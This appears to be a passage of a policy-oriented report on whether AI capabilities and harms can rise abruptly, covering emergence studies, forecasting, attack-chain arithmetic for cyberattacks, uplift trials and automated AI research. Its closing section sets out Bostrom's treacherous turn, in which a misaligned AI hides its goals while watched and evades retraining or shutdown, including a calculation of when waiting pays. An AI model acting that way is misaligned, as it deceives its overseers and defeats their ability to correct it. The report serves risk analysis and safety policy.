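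The figure of 2.2 applies only to the paper's training text and method of splitting it into tokens. Improvement began abruptly, but scores then climbed gradually, so a developer who tested often would still have seen a weak version of the ability before a strong one.

Sharper changes can happen inside a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises the best-known case, "grokking", which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. Power's team trained small networks on modular arithmetic, which is used for clock times, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks first memorised the examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Long afterwards, they rather suddenly began to solve new problems perfectly. Rubin and colleagues later explained this as a phase transition, like water turning to steam. In their model of a simple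 network, memorising and applying the rule are two stable states, and small, steady adjustments to the weights eventually tip the network from one to the other.

Hong and Hong looked for something similar in language. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and tracked the words it produced. At one point early in training, it switched from fragments to mostly real words, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. This is weak evidence because it comes from one tiny model and a very basic skill. Grokking is better established, but it happens as training continues, so it doesn't show that a larger model will differ abruptly from a smaller one.

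Chance may affect whether an ability seems to appear abruptly as models grow. Training starts from random weights, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by one part in ten billion had as much effect as choosing new random values for all of them. Because training is expensive, researchers normally train only one model of each size, so they rarely see how much the result depends on chance.

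Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of different random starts. One task was to add numbers a few digits longer than any in the training examples. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successes rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Anyone who trained only one network per size could easily have seen a sudden jump. The two groups remained when the researchers used a measure that gave partial credit. No network succeeded below a minimum size, but some networks at that size already did very well.

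To test real language models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and replaced its final layers with random weights. They then retrained the version with half a billion parameters on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 random starts for each mixture. When the questions made up 5% of the text, nearly all 80 models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. When the share of questions exceeded 20%, all the models scored roughly 25% or higher. A version three times as large did so consistently when questions made up only 10% of the text. The groups differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, which is far from a dangerous skill. Still, the experiment suggests that abrupt jumps may have a third explanation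 besides a real threshold or an artifact of scoring: the odds of acquiring an ability may rise smoothly, while each individual model either has it or lacks it.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "emergence". In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell want to reserve it for cases where a system reorganises so that it can be described more simply, as when engineers describe water by its pressure instead of tracking every molecule. On that definition, a jump in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Havlík argues that the abilities are emergent because nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single artificial neurons, and that arguments about scoring miss this. Neither view helps a government predict when the next ability will appear.

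### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Whether an ability improves smoothly is a separate question from whether anyone could have forecast its arrival. Water turns to steam abruptly, but at a known temperature. A skill may improve smoothly for years while nobody measures it in a way that shows the improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues mostly answered the question of whether abilities improve smoothly as models grow. To forecast an ability with p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer, a researcher still has to pick the right task in advance, measure p in small models and extend its curve accurately. Small errors in p become large errors in the forecast. If an answer has 20 tokens and the researcher predicts p = 0.95, the model should get 36% of answers entirely right. If p turns out to be 0.98, it gets 67%.

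Experts have misjudged whether making a model larger would give it a new ability. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training method might be the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without such a redesign.

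Smaller models can also have abilities that larger ones lack. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA performed at about the level of guessing, but a version of PaLM with less than half as many parameters did better. Wei and colleagues think better training data may be one reason. A forecast that an ability needs a model of a certain size can therefore go out of date when somebody finds a better way to train models.

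Scores often fail to follow a simple trend, even in hindsight. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to read, or showed no trend. Simple extrapolation would have failed on these 28 tasks, but only some of them showed sudden jumps. The details of the test also mattered. On one set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. The teams had offered different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

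Some of this unreliability may be avoidable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on a model of 268 million. The results depended mostly on how thoroughly they had tuned the training settings, such as how much the weights change at each step. When they tried 4 settings for each size, they saw no scaling law at all. With 64 they got a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. Many earlier researchers had probably tried too few. But this law predicts loss. The researchers accept that, although models with equal loss have equal abilities when the training data is held fixed, those abilities are often hard to know in advance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast task scores without assuming any particular curve. It too describes reliable prediction as an unsolved problem.

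The most direct attempt to forecast an ability while every available model still lacks it is Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more examples bring it forward further. They described each score as a flat line that bends upwards at a certain loss:

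score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted a curve to show how E moves:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Extending the curve back to the few examples that a user might put in an ordinary request gives a prediction of when a model will show the ability without fine-tuning.

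Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open-weight models, using versions with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters saved at many points during training. They chose four tests on which larger models had already shown the ability, so they could check their predictions. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four. In some cases the method worked using only models trained with a quarter of the computation at which the ability appeared. If a company quadrupled its training computation every year, a hypothetical rate, that would give it a year's notice.

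A year's warning would be useful to a regulator, though not necessarily long enough to pass a law. The method also requires somebody to know which ability to look for and to collect examples of it, often a few hundred. This is easy for mathematics, but for a dangerous ability it means assembling worked examples of the dangerous task and deliberately teaching it to a model, which only a few organisations could do safely. The method also can't predict an ability that nobody has thought of. Ganguli and colleagues stress that people can ask a language model about anything, so its makers may not know most of what it can do until someone asks. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that they could get it to discuss any subject.

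### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence comes from models that learned mainly by predicting text. Developers now also train frontier models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks, such as writing code that passes tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. None of the experiments described here tracked how an ability changed during reinforcement learning on that scale.

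The argument about scoring also applies to current models, because it concerns how people mark answers and not how the model learned. In Lee and Brumley's V8 test, for example, counting only finished attacks would have hidden most of GPT-5.5's progress. The formula p^L fits current models less well, because it multiplies the chances of getting each step right at the first attempt. A model that checks its work and fixes its mistakes can finish a long task even if it often goes wrong.

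The link between loss and ability is less well supported. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had the same abilities when they had learned from the same text. But reinforcement learning adds abilities after pre-training, so two models with identical pre-training loss could end up with very different skills. A developer therefore can't predict these added skills from the pre-training curve. Snell and colleagues also used pre-training loss to measure a model's progress in their forecasts, and they did not test whether their method works for abilities that come from reinforcement learning.

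It is also unknown whether chance affects frontier models as much as the small ones that Zhao and colleagues trained. Testing this directly would require training the same frontier model many times. Ganguli and colleagues mention older research in which programs learned Atari games by reinforcement learning, and the results varied greatly when only the random starting point changed. If language models behave similarly, a developer could repeat a training run with the same recipe and get a model with an ability that the first one lacked, and tests on the first model would not have revealed it.

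## How steady progress can produce an abrupt rise in harm

Even if every ability of an AI model grew smoothly, the harm that people do with models could rise abruptly. The formula p^L, which explained why strict marking makes test scores jump, also works for attack chains, with steps in place of tokens. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, and failures are independent,

chance of completing the attack = p^n

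Giving partial credit for incomplete attacks would not make this jump in harm more gradual, because an attacker who needs control of a whole network may gain little from almost getting it.

### The arithmetic of an attack chain

Taking over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, requires 32 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 3% of its attacks. At 95% it completes 19%, and at 99% it completes 72%. The small per-step improvement from 90% to 95% therefore lets the model complete more than five times as many attacks.

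Evidence suggests that models are becoming more reliable in this way. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran models from several generations on the same tasks five times each. On five of six tests, including one of hacking skills, newer models succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could do at all. The exception was a medical test.

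The more steps an attack takes, the longer its success rate stays near zero as the reliability of each step improves. A chain of 10 steps succeeds 35% of the time at 90% reliability per step, 60% at 95% and 90% at 99%. A chain of 100 steps practically never succeeds at 90%, and succeeds 0.6% of the time at 95% and 37% at 99%. Since real targets differ in how many steps they take, total harm should rise more gradually than the curve for any one target. Attacks succeed against the easiest targets first, which warns the people who run the others. However, many organisations run the same software, so a single new ability can shorten the chain for all of them at once. The best-defended targets, where an attack might do the most damage, also probably have the longest chains.

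A model's success on separate tasks can also be a poor guide to its success on a chain of them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that could write code or analyse a network but failed when they had to put such tasks in order or fix their own mistakes. This seems to be changing, as Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that models can now link single tasks into full operations.

### Retries, shared failures and detection

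The formula p^n gives the attacker only one attempt, but trying again often costs little when the target is software. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^k

With 90% reliability per step, s is 3.4%, and 50 attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

Detection works against this. Suppose that each failed attempt has a one-in-five chance of alerting the owner, who then locks the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then only s / (s + 0.2 × (1 − s)). For a 32-step chain, the three cases compare as follows:

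| Chance of getting each step right | One attempt | 50 independent attempts, no detection | Unlimited attempts, one failure in five detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 85% | 0.6% | 24% | 3% |
| 90% | 3% | 83% | 15% |
| 95% | 19% | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99.9% | 93% |

An attacker who can retry freely can succeed with a less reliable model, so attacks become feasible sooner. For an even chance of success, an attacker with one attempt needs a model that gets each step right 98% of the time, while 87% is enough with 50 attempts. Suppose that the failure rate per step halves every six months (an invented figure). Reliability then rises from 80% to 90% in six months, and the chance of success with 50 attempts rises from 4% to 83%. A legislature waiting for successful attacks would have seen very few six months earlier. With detection, the chance reaches only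 15% in the same period.

Making 50 attempts helps an attacker much less if they all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, a success rate of 3.4% could mean that the model always gets into 3.4% of networks and never into the rest. Repeated attempts on one network would then not raise the chance of success. But a criminal who will accept any victim can try 50 different networks, and the chance of getting into at least one is again 83%. Shared causes of failure therefore protect a particular target much better than they protect society as a whole.

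McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of retries on five tests of programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Letting a model submit more than one answer raised its success rate by 6 to 17 percentage points. They also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped least on tasks where the model's actions change its environment. Hacking is such a task, although their comparison did not include it.

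An attacker who can check each step does not have to start again when one fails. If each step works 90% of the time, and the attacker can detect a failure and retry once, the success rate per step rises to 99%. The 32-step chain then succeeds 72% of the time instead of 3%, with no improvement in the model. This requires quick, clear feedback, which is much easier to get from a computer than from a laboratory experiment.

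### The last missing step

So far every step has been equally hard, but real chains usually have some steps that are much harder than others. Economists have a well-known model of such chains. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in cold weather. In Kremer's model, a product's value depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together:

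output ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here q is the average share of the product's value that remains after a worker performs one task. In a chain of tasks, quantity can't make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. Improving one task is therefore worth more when the other tasks go well.

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model gets 31 of them right 99% of the time each but manages the remaining step only 10% of the time. The model succeeds in 7% of attempts. If it improves to 90% on the weak step, it succeeds in 66%. If the other 31 steps had been only 80% reliable, the same improvement would have raised success from 0.01% to 0.09%, which nobody would notice. A long period of progress can therefore produce little visible harm until somebody solves the limiting step. The solution could come from a better model, a new piece of software or one hired specialist.

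A government can see such a change coming only if it knows which step is the obstacle. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) recommends concentrating measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a small amount of help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

Defenders can use the same arithmetic to stop most attacks by making one unavoidable step very hard, without changing the others. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* applies this arithmetic to whole economies, where a problem at any point in a production chain can cut output substantially.

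### Taking the person out of the chain

Sometimes the slowest or least reliable part of the chain is the person using the model. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a firm decides where to keep people. In its model, a person has to check the result of any standalone AI step, but when several AI steps follow one another, the person checks only the final result. Adding a step to the sequence saves a check but makes the final result less likely to be right.

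Suppose that a job has ten steps and that one check takes six minutes. A person who checks every step, and has the AI redo each failure, spends 60/p minutes on average. A person who checks only the end, and restarts the whole run if it went wrong, spends 6/p^10 minutes:

| Chance of getting each step right | Checking every step | Checking only the end |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86 minutes | 212 minutes |
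| 80% | 75 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 90% | 67 minutes | 17 minutes |

At about 77% reliability, it becomes worth dropping nine of the ten checks at once. Demirer and colleagues conclude that AI may improve for a while with little effect on how firms use it, then abruptly change how they use it once it passes a threshold. Their data on existing jobs support part of the theory, since people use AI for consecutive steps far more often than chance would produce, but they do not show the abrupt change.

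Two studies by RAND, a research institute, suggest how large the effect could be in hacking. AISI commissioned the first, a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges and let half the participants use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Overall, AI access made no statistically significant difference on the three complete attack chains. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. The models helped novices most with the first few questions, and they refused at least one request from half of their users.

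In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program in which a model works on its own. Using models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process hung.

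The second study also used newer models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the person. The targets had no active defenders, and in at least one case a model saved time by building on what another model had done to the target. That reuse weakens the result somewhat, but also shows that one attacker's failed attempt can make the next attempt easier.

The user's skill may still matter. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that many teams that had planned to work alongside an AI assistant instead handed it whole tasks under time pressure. Experts tended to get good results this way, while novices often wrote poor instructions and failed.

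Economics also gives a reason to expect people to stay in the chain. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that going from partial to full automation is disproportionately expensive for most tasks, because the last gains in accuracy cost the most. This is a good argument for a firm that has to deliver reliable work, but it is weaker for an attacker who can accept a 10% success rate and so doesn't need those last gains.

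### More computation for the same model

Users can also get more out of an existing model by letting it work for longer. Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may read and write on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when this limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models went from completing hacking tasks that take an expert about 2 hours to completing tasks that take about 14, both with 80% reliability. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI had earlier estimated, improvements to the models themselves would take about thirteen months to produce the same sevenfold increase. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

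This much computation is inexpensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with Irregular, reports an average cost of around $10 per attempt at the 50-million-token limit, with the most expensive attempt costing less than $60. Each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains eventually become costly. But a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. A regulator who saw only the 5% figure could judge the model safe, even though an ordinary user could make it dangerous for a few dollars.

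Better tools also contribute. In AISI's tests, software replaced older parts of a model's working record with a summary whenever the record grew too long, so the model could continue. AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain came from this software rather than the model.

Cost also creates a threshold. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt on a 32-step chain costs $10, a success costs about $290 at 90% reliability per step, $52 at 95% and $14 at 99%. A criminal who expects to make $100 from each victim would lose money at 90% and make a profit at 95%, so the number of attempts may jump at the same time as the success rate. Cheaper computation can have the same effect, because halving the price of an attempt lowers the cost per success as much as doubling the success rate.

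More computation doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, all the models stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

### The objection from bottlenecks

All of this describes what a model can do in a test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will be limited by how fast people and organisations change, citing regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political opposition. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. If they are right, even a sudden jump in capability might lead to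 only a slow rise in harm.

The record gives this view some support. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated such an attack as a future event, although developers and government institutes consider it a credible concern. This is fairly weak evidence, because very few successes would also be expected until shortly before the threshold if an attack depends on a long chain of steps.

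The best direct evidence for a bottleneck comes from a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and could repeat each task as often as they liked, but nobody taught them the methods. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

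The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Its members also got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This pattern would be expected if AI helps with many steps but a few hard ones remain. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

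The trial does not show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial may have understated the difficulty of a real project, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous process. But it may also have understated what AI can contribute, because it used models from mid-2025 and four hours of training may not have taught novices to use them well. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case.

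*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including about which materials and method to use. The poor results were therefore partly due to the models, and not only to the participants' lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Developers have since reduced this weakness, and models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, but nobody has published a trial of the same size with the newer models.

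On biology tasks that people can do at a computer, AI made a large difference even in 2025. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results for comparison. The study had only 57 participants, but its result differs strikingly from the laboratory trial's. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so here too the person sometimes limited the result.

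Current models have trouble planning laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five models records from real laboratories and asked them what to do next in 20 situations. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They did much better at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that the models had the knowledge they needed. If their difficulty is in using that knowledge, better instructions or software might fix it without a new model.

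### Do the same bottlenecks slow attackers?

The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues list mostly affect people who follow rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields, largely for safety reasons. A hospital needs approval, insurance, trained staff and a tool that almost never fails, while criminals need no approval and can use a tool that fails nine times out of ten, as long as failed attempts do them little harm. Slow organisations can also make attacks easier, since a company that takes months to install a security fix stays vulnerable until it does.

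Attackers have bottlenecks too. They have to find victims, stay hidden, turn access into money or damage, and avoid arrest. A small criminal group has little bureaucracy but may also have few people it can trust. If AI makes breaking into networks easy, one of these other steps may become the bottleneck, and harm would then rise less than the number of break-ins.

Many more of these obstacles remain for physical attacks. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains that checking a candidate solution in mathematics or programming takes almost no time or money, so a program can generate and test huge numbers of them. In biology, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could retry as often as they liked, but only one in seventeen finished in eight weeks. An attacker would also have to obtain equipment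 and materials without attracting attention, which the trial did not require. The objection from bottlenecks is therefore strong for physical harm, though better advice and automated laboratory equipment could weaken it.

It is much weaker for attacks on badly protected computers, where retrying is easy, feedback is immediate and a model can do nearly all the steps itself. The main remaining obstacle is detection, which many organisations do poorly. A long period without a biological attack is therefore weak evidence of how close a serious digital attack may be.

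Trials with people are the best way to test whether a bottleneck still holds, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when all three companies already had newer models.

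## Automated AI research and hidden aims as causes of a sudden turn

AI models' hacking ability was doubling every few months while people still did most of the AI research. If AI takes over that research, years of progress might happen in months. A model could also become dangerous without gaining any new ability, if it had behaved well only for as long as it needed to. Both ideas are older than today's language models.

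### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how automated AI research could cause a sudden jump in capability. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

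Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that the explosion doesn't necessarily follow. Better machines speed up research, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

Economists compare the two effects by looking at software efficiency, which doubles when a developer can reach the same level of ability with half the computation. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency then roughly doubles the effective research effort, because the same chips do twice as much work. What matters is how much efficiency the extra effort buys:

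r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. That raises research effort by more than the previous round did, so progress keeps speeding up. If r is below 1, progress slows down unless somebody adds chips or people. Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, then take very different times:

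| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 20% less time than the one before | 27 months |
| The same time | 5 years |
| 20% more time than the one before | 13 years |

In the first case, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 30 months. Physical limits would stop the doublings well before then, but a great deal could change first.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that r is about 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. But AI does not yet do all the research, so they also asked how much a better model adds to research effort. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and the loop sustains itself only if those points double research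 effort, which requires about 15% more effort per point.

The economists roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. The estimate rests on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, a gain the economists consider very likely too high. At 9% per point, a doubling of software efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and the loop dies out. But the economists think the figure has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

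### Scarce chips and partial automation

The main counter-argument is that AI research consists largely of experiments, which need scarce computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. Economists' estimates of how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips are inconclusive.

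Some improvements also seem to help mainly very large models. One study estimated that software efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might therefore discover methods that it could not fully use. But researchers may have found methods suited to large models because companies kept building larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of methods.

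Partial automation could produce a temporary spurt in AI progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making that process free would lower the total only to $50 million. Such a spurt could still bring a dangerous ability forward by several months, even though it is not an explosion.

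Cunningham and colleagues also think AI progress might accelerate mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while messier work changes slowly. This would limit the effect on the economy, but it is less reassuring about hacking, because a program can usually check whether an exploit works.

### Can AI do the research?

Researchers have to choose good experiments as well as write code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments separately, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. Twenty AI models and 24 human experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a single AI model wrote and ran the code for all of them. They had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

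Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as this standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost about $280, compared with $9,100 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since.

This weakens the argument from scarce chips, because a laboratory that chooses better experiments gets more out of each chip. Cunningham and colleagues left this skill out of their calculation. Jaffe and Sherburn added it and found that the loop sustains itself across most of the plausible range if AI directs every experiment and the company spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only under favourable assumptions.

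But the quality of the models' final results doubled at a steady rate, about every 15 months, throughout the period. The problems also came with quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the short format may be partly responsible.

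In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, then disregarded any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

The models have progressed on these problems mainly by getting better at improving known ideas, not by finding new ones. How much this slows a company down depends on how much progress comes from each kind of work. Improvements to known ideas may also run out once AI has made the easy ones.

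### Research speed at Anthropic

Tests of separate skills can't measure how fast a whole company is progressing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit METR, used Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. In April, Anthropic had credited an earlier speed-up to its human researchers.

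Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors.

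Public data would have given less warning. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

A doubling of research speed does not show that the loop sustains itself, because AI assistance might add no further speed, and progress would then continue at the new rate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Even without further acceleration, a law that takes two years to pass would now arrive after what used to be four years of progress.

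It has also become hard to agree on whether a warning sign has appeared. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly a doubling of the earlier pace with AI as the plausible cause. The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

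### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasts vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. A simple model by Thomas Kwa, listed among METR's *Notes*, predicted in February that AI would do 99% of AI research by about 2032. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into another model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

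Earlier forecasters were more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computation (computing power combined with software efficiency) would start growing three times as fast by 2029. People with an excellent forecasting record gave 8%.

Even a fairly low probability of an intelligence explosion matters for the timing of a law. Suppose the chance of one before 2029 is one in five. A legislature that started work in December 2026 and took two years to pass a law would finish around the end of 2028, so there would be about a one-in-five chance that the explosion came first.

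### The treacherous turn

The second idea needs no acceleration. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI system's conduct could change abruptly while its abilities grew smoothly. He called this a treacherous turn. The argument has six premises:

1. Training has given the system goals that its developers did not intend.
2. The system plans ahead, so it takes into account how well it will achieve those goals later.
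3. It understands its position: people are watching, and they can retrain it or switch it off.
4. While it is weak, openly pursuing its own goals would fail and cost it any later chance, so behaving well serves those goals best.
5. The developers judge it mainly by its behaviour, so they can't distinguish it from a system with good goals.
6. Its abilities grow until people can no longer stop it.

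The system then no longer has a reason to behave well, and its conduct changes without warning. Bostrom warned that the safety record might look steadily better until then, because a more capable system would better understand what its developers wanted to see.

People dispute the first two premises most. A language model may have no lasting goals at all, only habits that vary with the request. The fourth premise depends on the system's prospects. Let p be its chance of success if it acts now, q its chance if it waits until it is stronger, and s the chance that it is still running with the same goals by then. Waiting is better if

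s × q > p

With a 1% chance of success now and a 50% chance later, the system should wait unless s is below 2%. But if developers replace or retrain their models every few months, s may be very small, and a misaligned system would have reason to act early, when it would probably fail. If its successor is likely to share its goals, it has less reason to act early.

### The sharp left turn

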